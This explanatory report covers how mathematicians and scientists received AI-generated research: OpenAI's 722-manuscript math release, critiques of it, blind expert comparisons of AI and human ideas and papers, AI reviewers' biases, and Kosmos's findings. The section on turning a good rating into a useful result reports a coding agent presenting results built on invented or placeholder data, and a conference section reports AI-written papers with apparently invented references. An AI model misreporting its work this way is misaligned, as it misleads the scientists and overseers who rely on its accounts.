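All three results were also short. Victor Wang, another member of the team, said that checking the unit-distance proof went smoothly because the complete argument fit on a few pages. He said people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been a bit longer.

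## How did mathematicians receive hundreds of AI results at once?

Checking the unit-distance proof went smoothly because it was short and nine experts wanted to read it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, and mathematicians had to decide which ones to read.

### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts report progress on 372 problems or groups of related problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI gave an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That is about 234 claimed complete solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

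Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had formalized 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Other figures range from about a fifth to a half, perhaps because some are based on papers and others on results.

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers after a sign error and repaired 14 others. The withdrawals probably explain why some reports count 719 manuscripts instead of 722. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, but the real share of faulty papers is probably higher, because few people could have read much of it in four days. Human papers need corrections too, and when Axiom checked the classification of finite simple groups, it found about two minor errors per published paper.

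A week earlier, nine mathematicians had published advice on how to handle such a release in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Gowers, Hairer and Wood. The group surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies before making its recommendations. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on this advice. The company followed some parts of it more closely than others.

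| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
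| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Formalized about 42% |
| Say how many problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number attempted |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| Fund the work of understanding the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI openly rejected the first recommendation. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's defense that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists.

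Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average result costs between $100 and $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If a failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, complained that OpenAI had described its method only as the "same procedure" with an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he points out that readers could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with help from Lean. He also says that nothing was known about the failure rate, which is too strong, since OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted. But that total doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve, which a mathematician deciding whether to try a similar method would want to know.

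### Results that experts recognized immediately

The result that drew the most attention concerns the zeta function. Apart from a well-understood family, its zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing region at the edge of this strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the strip has a real part below 1/8.

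This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. The standard estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is now off by at most about $x^{7/8}$, ignoring smaller factors. For $x = 10^{24}$, that bound is $10^{21}$, while the full Riemann hypothesis would give a bound of about $10^{12}$.

*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, the mathematics chair at Rutgers University, as saying that a person who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote two days after the release that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Experts could react quickly because they had known the statement for decades and could easily check its formal version, which takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. A follow-up paper appeared within days.

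Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis made the bound of 7/8 obsolete. Anyone who studies the 199 pages now does so for the method. It uses a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers by filtering out others) to combine two existing ways of comparing quantities. Researchers have less reason to spend months on a proof if another AI result may soon replace the theorem.

The solution to another famous problem was harder to judge. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. The same question about fractions was still open. For example, the equation $4x^2 = 1$ has the solution 1/2 but no whole-number solution. OpenAI's paper settles the question in 62 pages but relies on two other new results from the model, which nobody had confirmed by October 10. If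 each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance.

Some mathematicians recognized their own ideas. Roman Sauer had often used a trick from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages, that replaces a geometric space with an object divided into layers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on a blog for mathematicians, Sauer reports finding the trick, and two papers that developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". They were evidently clear enough for him to spot the idea overnight, but he had used it for years, and a reader new to it would have had to work much harder.

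### Complaints about the writing and the release

Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, had only glanced at the papers when he wrote to Proofs and Prompts. He thought that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" and that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. If a specialist needed one week per paper, reading all 722 would take one person about 15 years. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work, but only a few are qualified to read any given paper. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list, so group theorists had an especially large amount to read.

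Wilton objected mainly to how OpenAI had released the results. He argued that open problems are a shared resource, built up over decades or centuries, that gives mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He said OpenAI had used up many of these problems at once, with models that learned from papers mathematicians had made available for free. He also criticized the company for naming no human authors and not submitting its papers to journals.

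The last two objections are weaker than they look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) confirms that the manuscripts credit only "OpenAI". But mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand it, so naming employees who did not understand these proofs would have been misleading. Sending hundreds of papers to journals would also have put the whole burden on referees. AGMAI recommends submitting a result to a journal only if some mathematician fully understands it.

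Others worried about what would be left for people to do. Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject. Nicholas Williams was sad about the end of an era in which solving problems distinguished mathematicians, though he noted that mathematicians also decide which conjectures are worth making.

These reactions show what kinds of opinion mathematicians held, but not how common each was. Proofs and Prompts asked for "gut feeling" and published what people chose to send, so mathematicians with strong opinions were more likely to appear. The Verge spoke to more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", but its reporters chose whom to ask.

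### DeMillo and Lipton's three objections

DeMillo, Lipton and a third author argued in 1979 that proofs depend on a social process. In November, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) applied that argument to OpenAI's release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call the release industrial pollution and make three objections, which they label specification, regress and utility.

#### Specification

A formal proof is useful only if its definitions match the original question. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

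$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century to find a definition that excluded such cases.

The hollow cube shows why definitions matter, but it is a poor argument against Lean. If the definition includes the hollow cube, the formula is false, and a sound checker will reject any proof of it. Somebody still has to read the definitions, which is easy for the zeta function and harder for results that need new definitions. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

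DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report "FAILED" on truly interesting theorems. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which passed in November, is a counterexample.

#### Regress

The second objection is that the checker also needs checking. DeMillo and Lipton say that a reader has to trust the model that wrote the argument, the software that translated it into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. But the reader doesn't have to trust the model, since the kernel checks its work, and has to trust the translation only for the statement and definitions.

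Faults in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, are a concern. In the summer of 2026, AI tools exposed several faults in Lean, which accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $n$ with $3n + 1$. Nanoda, a separate checker, missed the error too. Two checkers that each miss 1% of faulty proofs will both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they share the same flaw.

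DeMillo and Lipton fear that one undetected fault in a shared library could undermine everything built on it, because a single contradiction lets a checker accept any statement. But mathematicians relied on the classification of finite simple groups for twenty years while its proof had a large gap. Programmers can also fix a checker and rerun all the old proofs, which is impossible with referees. DeMillo and Lipton cite OpenAI's withdrawal of three papers as evidence of a fragile system, but the withdrawals followed a sign error. Lean is very good at catching such errors, so the papers presumably had no complete formal proof.

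#### Utility

The third objection is that even if every proof is correct, an unreadable one may be of little use. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from it.

That is too strict, because people use theorems without reading their proofs. DeMillo and Lipton say that results which assume an unproved conjecture are already valid as conditional statements, but someone who needs the conclusion also has to know that the conjecture is true. For instance, the 7/8 result turns some methods that rely on random choices into ones with a guaranteed answer, though the practical gain is small because the random versions are already fast.

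DeMillo and Lipton also say that AI proofs consist of brute-force steps and offer no reusable ideas. The matrix multiplication proof from the same release is a counterexample, since Li found a general lemma in it and used the lemma to answer a different question. Their point that human attention is limited is stronger. People can't learn from a proof they don't have time to read, even if it is full of ideas, and OpenAI published hundreds at once.

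András Juhász of the University of Oxford had defended a very different view in October, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. For Juhász, the goal is to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, so a correct proof is progress even if it is unexplained, and a good explanation would be further progress. This position is more convincing on whether such results are worth having than on who should explain them.

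#### A test at a conference

DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company choose one important result and submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts. The company would then send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. This resembles Tao's rule that authors should be able to give a clear talk on what they publish. The talk would test the speaker's understanding more than the AI system's writing, but it would force the company to digest a result before asking others to read it.

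They are less fair about referees. They accuse AI companies of violating the ethics of peer review because the companies hand-pick the experts who screen manuscripts, and those experts know where the manuscripts came from. Companies do have a conflict of interest when they choose their own referees, but referees in mathematics normally know who wrote a paper.

### Evidence of use since October

Mathematicians simplified and extended OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof in several papers within five weeks, which is the clearest evidence that people have built on the release. But matrix multiplication is one of 372 problems, and many specialists were already working on it.

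*What the Machine Invented* covers more problems in less depth. Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University searched 38 of the 372 groups for new lemmas, constructions and methods of proof. For each group, Xie lists the ideas, their likely sources and any reservations, and identifies eleven patterns that recur across fields. Such a catalog could help a specialist decide what to read. But Xie worked alone across nine areas of mathematics, calls the judgments of novelty provisional, and leaves the validity and possible reuse of the ideas for later study, so most of them have not yet been shown to be useful. Aryal used OpenAI's Lean code as data for comparing AI and human proofs, which didn't require anyone to learn the mathematics.

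Mathematicians have also set up forums to discuss AI papers. Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples had started one before the release. According to *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), the site lets mathematicians examine, correct and eventually validate AI results, and work out who contributed what when an argument comes from thousands of prompts. In November, a committee of mathematicians used Tao's blog to announce another forum, MathHelm (2026), and cited the 722 manuscripts as a reason for it.

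These sites can keep people from unknowingly repeating each other's checks of a paper, but they don't increase the number of experts. Many of the AI proofs in the Erdős problems database already had no expert to vouch for them.

A shortage of volunteers is partly a problem of incentives. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians who met on October 22 and 23 recommend that universities give credit for turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics, and that the profession stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result. They also suggest that a paper using a theorem should cite whichever version helps its readers most, so a mathematician who wrote a clear explanation could receive citations that would otherwise go to OpenAI's manuscript. It is too early to know whether hiring committees will follow these recommendations.

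### OpenAI's change of approach

On October 26, OpenAI announced three more major results, in mathematics, computer science and physics, and a new way of releasing them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organizing groups to study the results and advising on how to publish them.

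The shepherds recommended a different plan for each field. OpenAI published the mathematical result, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and left researchers to organize their own efforts to understand it. OpenAI planned to set up an outside group to interpret the proof of the computer science result, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held back the physics result until a group of experts had decided how to release it.

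Calling the manuscripts raw data is a fairly candid admission that they are not finished papers. But scientists who publish raw data normally explain how they collected it, and OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the October 6 results.

The new approach left some researchers dissatisfied. Those who spoke to The Verge were excited by the results but increasingly tired of OpenAI's behavior, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interviews, *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026). Many wanted the whole field to focus on checking the work, and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who would control the process. Brendan Hassett of Brown University thought the Kakeya result looked well supported, though he had not checked the Lean proof himself.

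AGMAI had anticipated this dispute in September. It asked companies to release important results as soon as possible, pay for the work of understanding them and leave mathematicians to direct that work. OpenAI's plan for the Kakeya result fits this advice reasonably well, but its plan for the physics result doesn't, because outsiders can't see the paper and so can't start to understand it, while the chosen experts get a head start.

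In November, OpenAI expanded a program that gives academic researchers free access to its leading models. The program has 200,000 places, according to OpenAI's *Science*. This access should help mathematicians who use AI to work through difficult proofs, as Amanov and colleagues did with matrix multiplication, but they will still need time to read the proofs.

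## Do experts rate AI-written papers and research ideas as highly as human ones?

The First Proof referees didn't grade human proofs alongside AI ones, so their scores couldn't show whether people would have done better. Researchers in machine learning and medicine have made that comparison by asking experts to score human and AI work without knowing which was which. These experts had no proof checker to verify claims, so their ratings mix correctness, writing and promise.

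### Ideas on paper

The best-known comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), looked at research ideas that nobody had tried yet. Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them by having the model repeatedly pick the better of two. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human proposals from the AI ones were right 50% of the time.

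Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84, and the difference held up in three statistical tests. They also found the AI ideas somewhat more exciting. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, but the AI score rose to 5.34 when a researcher picked the AI ideas by hand.

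The human ideas weren't their writers' best. Most writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is close to the middle. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of such tests, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that each person contributed one idea while the agent could choose from a large pool. Having more ideas to choose from may have helped the agent less than it seems, because its ranking method matched the experts' judgments only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance, when Si and colleagues tested it on the study's ideas.

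The experts agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time about which ideas were among the best and worst, compared with 66% for reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS 2021. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). A proposal could therefore score well for being exciting even if reviewers doubted it would work.

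### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas and see whether they worked, as reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Each researcher picked preferred topics and then received a random idea, without knowing whether a person or the agent had written it. They could adjust the experiments but not the basic method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, then handed in their code and a short paper. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the results blind, with four or five reviews per project.

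The table compares average scores for the 19 human and 24 AI ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Score (1–10) | Human, proposal | Human, finished | AI, proposal | AI, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind on every measure. To compare the falls, Si and colleagues subtracted the change in the human scores from the change in the AI scores. For the overall score, this gives

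$$(3.41 - 5.38) - (3.97 - 4.60) \approx -1.35,$$

so the AI ideas lost about 1.35 points more than the human ones. Such a difference would rarely arise by chance, and the same was true for the other three measures.

It is less clear whether the finished human projects were better. None of the final differences was statistically significant when each project was counted once. The three differences other than novelty become significant if each review is counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The first calculation is therefore safer, and its result is consistent with human and AI ideas being equally good once they have been carried out.

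Luck may also have exaggerated the fall. The 24 AI ideas had scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than the average AI idea in the 2024 study, and the 19 human ideas about a quarter of a point lower than the average human one. Scores that are high or low partly by luck tend to move back towards the average when new reviewers judge the same ideas. Luck could explain up to about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between how far the AI and human ideas' effectiveness scores fell, but not the remaining point.

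#### Why the scores fell

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and many assumed success. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper for any conference if the experiments worked, but that otherwise there might be no paper. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working, and deserves an 8 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't. The fair score is $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 3 = 4.5$, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8.

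Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed weaknesses that almost nobody had mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", got a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. One planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for having no human evaluation. This kind of replacement happened with six AI ideas and no human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than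 the human ideas' scores, so overambitious plans can't be the main reason.

If reviewers assume that proposals will succeed, they should overrate human proposals too, but the scores of those proposals hardly fell, except for the overall score. Perhaps experienced researchers discard many ideas that sound good but that they suspect will fail, while the agent had no such experience. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original.

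The people who carried out AI ideas spent about 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, which may have hurt the AI projects. However, reviewers found both groups' code equally good and their projects equally faithful to the original ideas. A bigger limitation is that both studies tested only ideas about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Models have improved a lot since then, so we can't infer much about how good their ideas are now. The result does show that experts' ratings of untested ideas are poor predictors of how the research will turn out.

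Later work is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues describe MLRC-Bench, a benchmark in which agents had to improve on existing methods in machine-learning competitions. Ratings of how innovative a method was had a correlation of −0.06 with how well it performed, so they did not help predict which methods would work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole range of AI ideas with the ideas in published human papers. The range matters to a field that relies on AI for ideas, since 4,000 suggestions are less helpful if 3,800 of them are repeats.

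### Papers before human reviewers

A finished paper is easier to judge than an idea, and papers written by The AI Scientist have gone through a real review process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that needs no starting code from people. It chose its own ideas within a workshop's broad theme, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. With the organizers' permission, the team submitted three of them to the workshop, which was part of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

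One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any successful paper. The other two didn't score high enough to be accepted.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, so one acceptance is weak evidence that the AI papers were good. One or none would get in about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show that they were worse than average either. The workshop also specifically invited negative results, and the accepted paper reported one.

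The team didn't edit the papers but chose the most promising outputs at each stage, so the papers weren't typical of the system's output. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. According to Scientific American, experts including Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, called the successful paper mediocre.

#### A medical comparison

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, ran a more direct comparison. Their system also covers the whole process from idea to manuscript, but for AI methods in medicine. Ten experts, each with more than five years' experience in the field, read 20 manuscripts about detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They didn't know which manuscripts came from the system and which were published human papers from the MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM conferences.

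The experts scored the papers from 1 to 5 for novelty, reproducibility, coherence, clarity and coverage. The AI papers did about as well as the human ones on the first four but slightly worse on coverage (3.44 against 3.68), probably because they used fewer datasets and compared their methods with fewer others. That is a good result for the system, since the human papers were published work.

But all 20 manuscripts were about one task, and the team selected them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system's methods can be needlessly complicated and don't perform as well as the best existing ones. The experts' scores for writing and novelty don't reflect these weaknesses, but a hospital looking for the most accurate way to detect eye disease would care more about performance than about writing or novelty.

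#### Conferences for AI papers

ICAIS 2025, a conference for both human and AI research, accepted one of the system's papers. *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted 31.7% of its 82 AI-generated submissions and 50.0% of its 32 human-written ones. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. With so few human papers, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if both kinds were equally likely to be accepted. ICAIS had a separate track for AI papers, so the experts probably knew which papers were AI-generated.

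Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers scored every submission. Human experts read only the 79 that averaged at least 4 out of 6, and they did not see the AI reviews. The organizers accepted 48 papers.

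An economics professor called one accepted paper, about simulated job markets, "really interesting" and said its results were well supported. Other reviewers found papers technically correct but lacking creativity. An automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of submissions. The check relied on web searches, so some flagged references may be real, but several authors also complained of invented references.

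Authors also reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. By these figures, the conference accepted about 12% of the almost fully automated papers and 21% of the others. Human guidance may have improved the papers, or better researchers may have chosen to stay more involved. Agents4Science had no human-written papers for comparison, and its experts never saw the two thirds of submissions that the AI reviewers had rejected, so it can't show how AI papers in general compare with human ones.

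AISSISTANT, a system in which people and AI agents write a paper together, has the same problem. In *AISSISTANT* (Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues, 2025), two researchers used it to produce 48 literature reviews and perspective papers, choosing among the agents' suggestions and correcting the text. Three independent experts reviewed each paper. The best-rated combination of model and settings averaged only 2.82 for literature reviews and 2.79 for perspective papers. These low scores suggest that the papers were poor, but the reviewers might also have been harsh on papers written without AI. The system used models from 2024, so its scores are mostly of historical interest.

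### What the AI reviewers said

Each of these studies also used AI reviewers, whose scores are easy to mistake for the experts'. For example, the medical study's introduction reports an average score of 4.60 for the system's papers right after describing the ten experts, but an AI reviewer gave that score. It is higher than the averages for human papers from ISBI (3.74) and BIBM (4.06) and slightly lower than the average for those from MICCAI (4.86).

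AI reviewers can also disagree so much that the choice of reviewer decides the result. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave the submissions an average of 2.30 out of 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.23. On the papers that human experts also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it showed only the positive results.

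Subtracting a fixed amount from AI reviewers' scores wouldn't reliably correct for leniency, because some AI reviewers are harsher than people. The ones that Baumann and colleagues tested were more generous than people, but GPT-5 was harsher than the human reviewers of the AISSISTANT papers. Among the perspective papers, GPT-5 gave the highest scores to those from a version of AISSISTANT that couldn't search the literature, which led Gaddipati and colleagues to suspect that GPT-5 couldn't tell real references from invented ones.

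The AI Scientist's own reviewer shows how a good average can hide a bias. Yamada and colleagues tested it on past ICLR papers using balanced accuracy, which is

$$1 - \tfrac12\,(\text{share of bad papers accepted} + \text{share of good papers rejected}),$$

where "good" means that the conference accepted the paper. On papers from 2025, the AI reviewer scored 66%, the same as human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment of 2021. But it accepted 52% of the bad papers and rejected 17% of the good ones, while for the human reviewers these figures were exactly the other way round. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, about 43% of the papers that the AI reviewer passed would be good, compared with 57% for the human reviewers. Its approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality, even though the two have the same balanced accuracy.

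An independent test of an earlier version had the opposite result. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system's reviewer rejected nine of ten human papers, including four that people had accepted. Ten papers are too few to measure its error rate, but a reviewer that can err this far in either direction cannot replace experts.

#### AI-written referee reports

AI systems have done better in blind comparisons of referee reports, another kind of scholarly writing. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reports with reports by well-paid experts, chosen because editors and authors had considered them unusually good. The AI reports scored higher on every measure. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors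 preferred the AI reports in the large majority of cases.

The biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models tend to think alike, so an AI judge may favor AI reports. He also argues that editors who haven't read a paper closely can't tell whether a report identifies its main scientific problems. The paper's authors can, and Li cites a study in which authors rated human reports higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But in a much larger survey at the conference AAAI-26, authors preferred AI reports in more categories than they preferred human ones. Their main complaints about the AI reports were weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length, problems mathematicians will recognize from AI proofs.

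Authors may prefer whichever report requires less work from them, so a better test is whether the criticisms are correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct, which makes AI reports a useful addition to human ones. But AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms about six times as often as human reviewers did, so replacing a whole panel with them would lose much of the variety of its feedback.

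### Can experts recognize AI writing?

A comparison is only blind if the judges can't guess who wrote each text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. They did worst with text, where only 2 of 24 results were clearly better than chance, and neither was about academic writing. In one study of full-length manuscripts, 20 experienced surgeons correctly identified whether a human or an AI was the author 54% of the time. In several studies, including that one, judges often thought that the AI texts were better and that humans had written them.

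Ramos's method makes it hard for a small study to show that judges did better than chance. It uses the number of judges as the sample size, even if each judged many texts, so 20 judges would need to be right about 72% of the time to count as better than chance. Average accuracy across the studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts was 58%, which may reflect a slight but real ability to identify AI-written text. Some people do much better. Two experienced raters of applications to a physical therapy program identified the AI-written statements 97% and 99% of the time.

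People are also better at spotting AI when they expect it. In one study of online conversations, participants who knew they might be talking to an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. The workshop reviewers who read The AI Scientist's papers had a similar warning, so some may have correctly guessed which ones were AI-written.

None of the studies of ideas and papers tested whether labeling a text as AI-written changes its rating. That would require showing the same text to some experts with the label and to others without it. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline ran this kind of test in 2023 with advertisements and campaign messages. People rated a text higher when they knew that a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI had written it made little difference. If scientists react the same way, reviewers who know who wrote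 each paper would favor human papers even without hostility towards AI. But scientists might well be more suspicious of AI-written papers, because papers, unlike advertisements, have authors who must answer for their data.

### From a good rating to a useful result

A reviewer usually sees only the paper, while someone who wants to build on it also depends on the code and data. Zhang and colleagues describe AstaBench, a benchmark that checks both. For 16% of the requirements it assessed, the paper appeared to meet the requirement but the code or other files contradicted it. In another test, Claude Code, an agent that writes software, reported results based on invented or placeholder data in eight of ten research tasks. Those agents are no longer current, but a reviewer who reads only the paper would miss the same problem in newer agents' work.

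A research survey can also impress judges without helping its readers. In SurveyBench, a test that Zhang and colleagues discuss, an AI model tries to answer questions about 20 topics using only AI-written surveys. One system's surveys scored 4.42 out of 5 for content but only 1.97 out of 10 on detailed questions about their topics. Another system's surveys scored slightly lower for content, at 4.20, but higher on the questions, at 3.19. Choosing by content rating would therefore favor the less useful surveys. Neither set answered many questions, though a human reader might get more out of them than the model did.

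AI models' ratings of ideas have a similar weakness. *HindSight* (2026) compares AI-generated ideas with papers published afterwards. An idea scores highly if it closely matches a paper that became influential and gets zero if it matches nothing. By this standard, AI judges overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel and undervalued ones that anticipated where research was going. But the standard is flawed, because an original idea that nobody else had would also get zero. It rewards predicting what researchers were about to do anyway, which is less useful to them than a good idea they would have missed.

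## Do researchers find AI-generated findings useful in their own work?

An expert can rate a finding without relying on it, but a scientist who builds on it may lose months if it is wrong. The scientist also gains little if colleagues already knew the finding or nobody can say what it does. Several groups have checked AI-generated findings one statement at a time, tested them in a laboratory or tried to use them in their daily work.

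### How much of a report can scientists rely on?

Kosmos, a system from the startup Edison Scientific, looks for findings in scientists' existing data. Given a dataset and a broad question, it works for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyze the data while others search the literature, and they add their results to a shared record. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then produces three or four reports in which each statement cites a paper or the analysis behind it.

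In a test described in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), expert scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. They marked 79.4% as supported overall, but the share varied by type of statement. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

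| Kind of statement | Supported | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

With only 19 interpretations, their true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, these weakest statements are probably the ones a biologist wants most, since they explain what the numbers mean. They are also the hardest to check, because no program can confirm that a change in some chemical explains why an animal recovered, whereas anyone can rerun a cited analysis.

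Mitchener and colleagues also estimated how much work a run replaces. They assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for one data analysis. An average run includes 1,500 papers and 166 analysis tasks, which makes

$$1500 \times 0.25 + 166 \times 2 = 707 \text{ hours},$$

or about four months of full-time work. Academic groups that had worked with the company gave a higher estimate, averaging 6.1 months for the findings from a long run.

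Neither figure measures the time a scientist saves. Few people would read 1,500 papers to answer one question, and the academic groups were guessing how long they would have taken. The estimates also leave out the time needed to find the wrong statements, which make up a fifth of the total.

### When scientists already have the answer

Researchers can test such a system by giving it a problem that someone has solved but not published. Aizad Kamal and colleagues had activated brain cells that lower body temperature in mice, and found that the cooling protected the animals' brains from injury. Kosmos was given their chemical measurements and asked why. It concluded, as Kamal's team already had, that cooled brains save energy by recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

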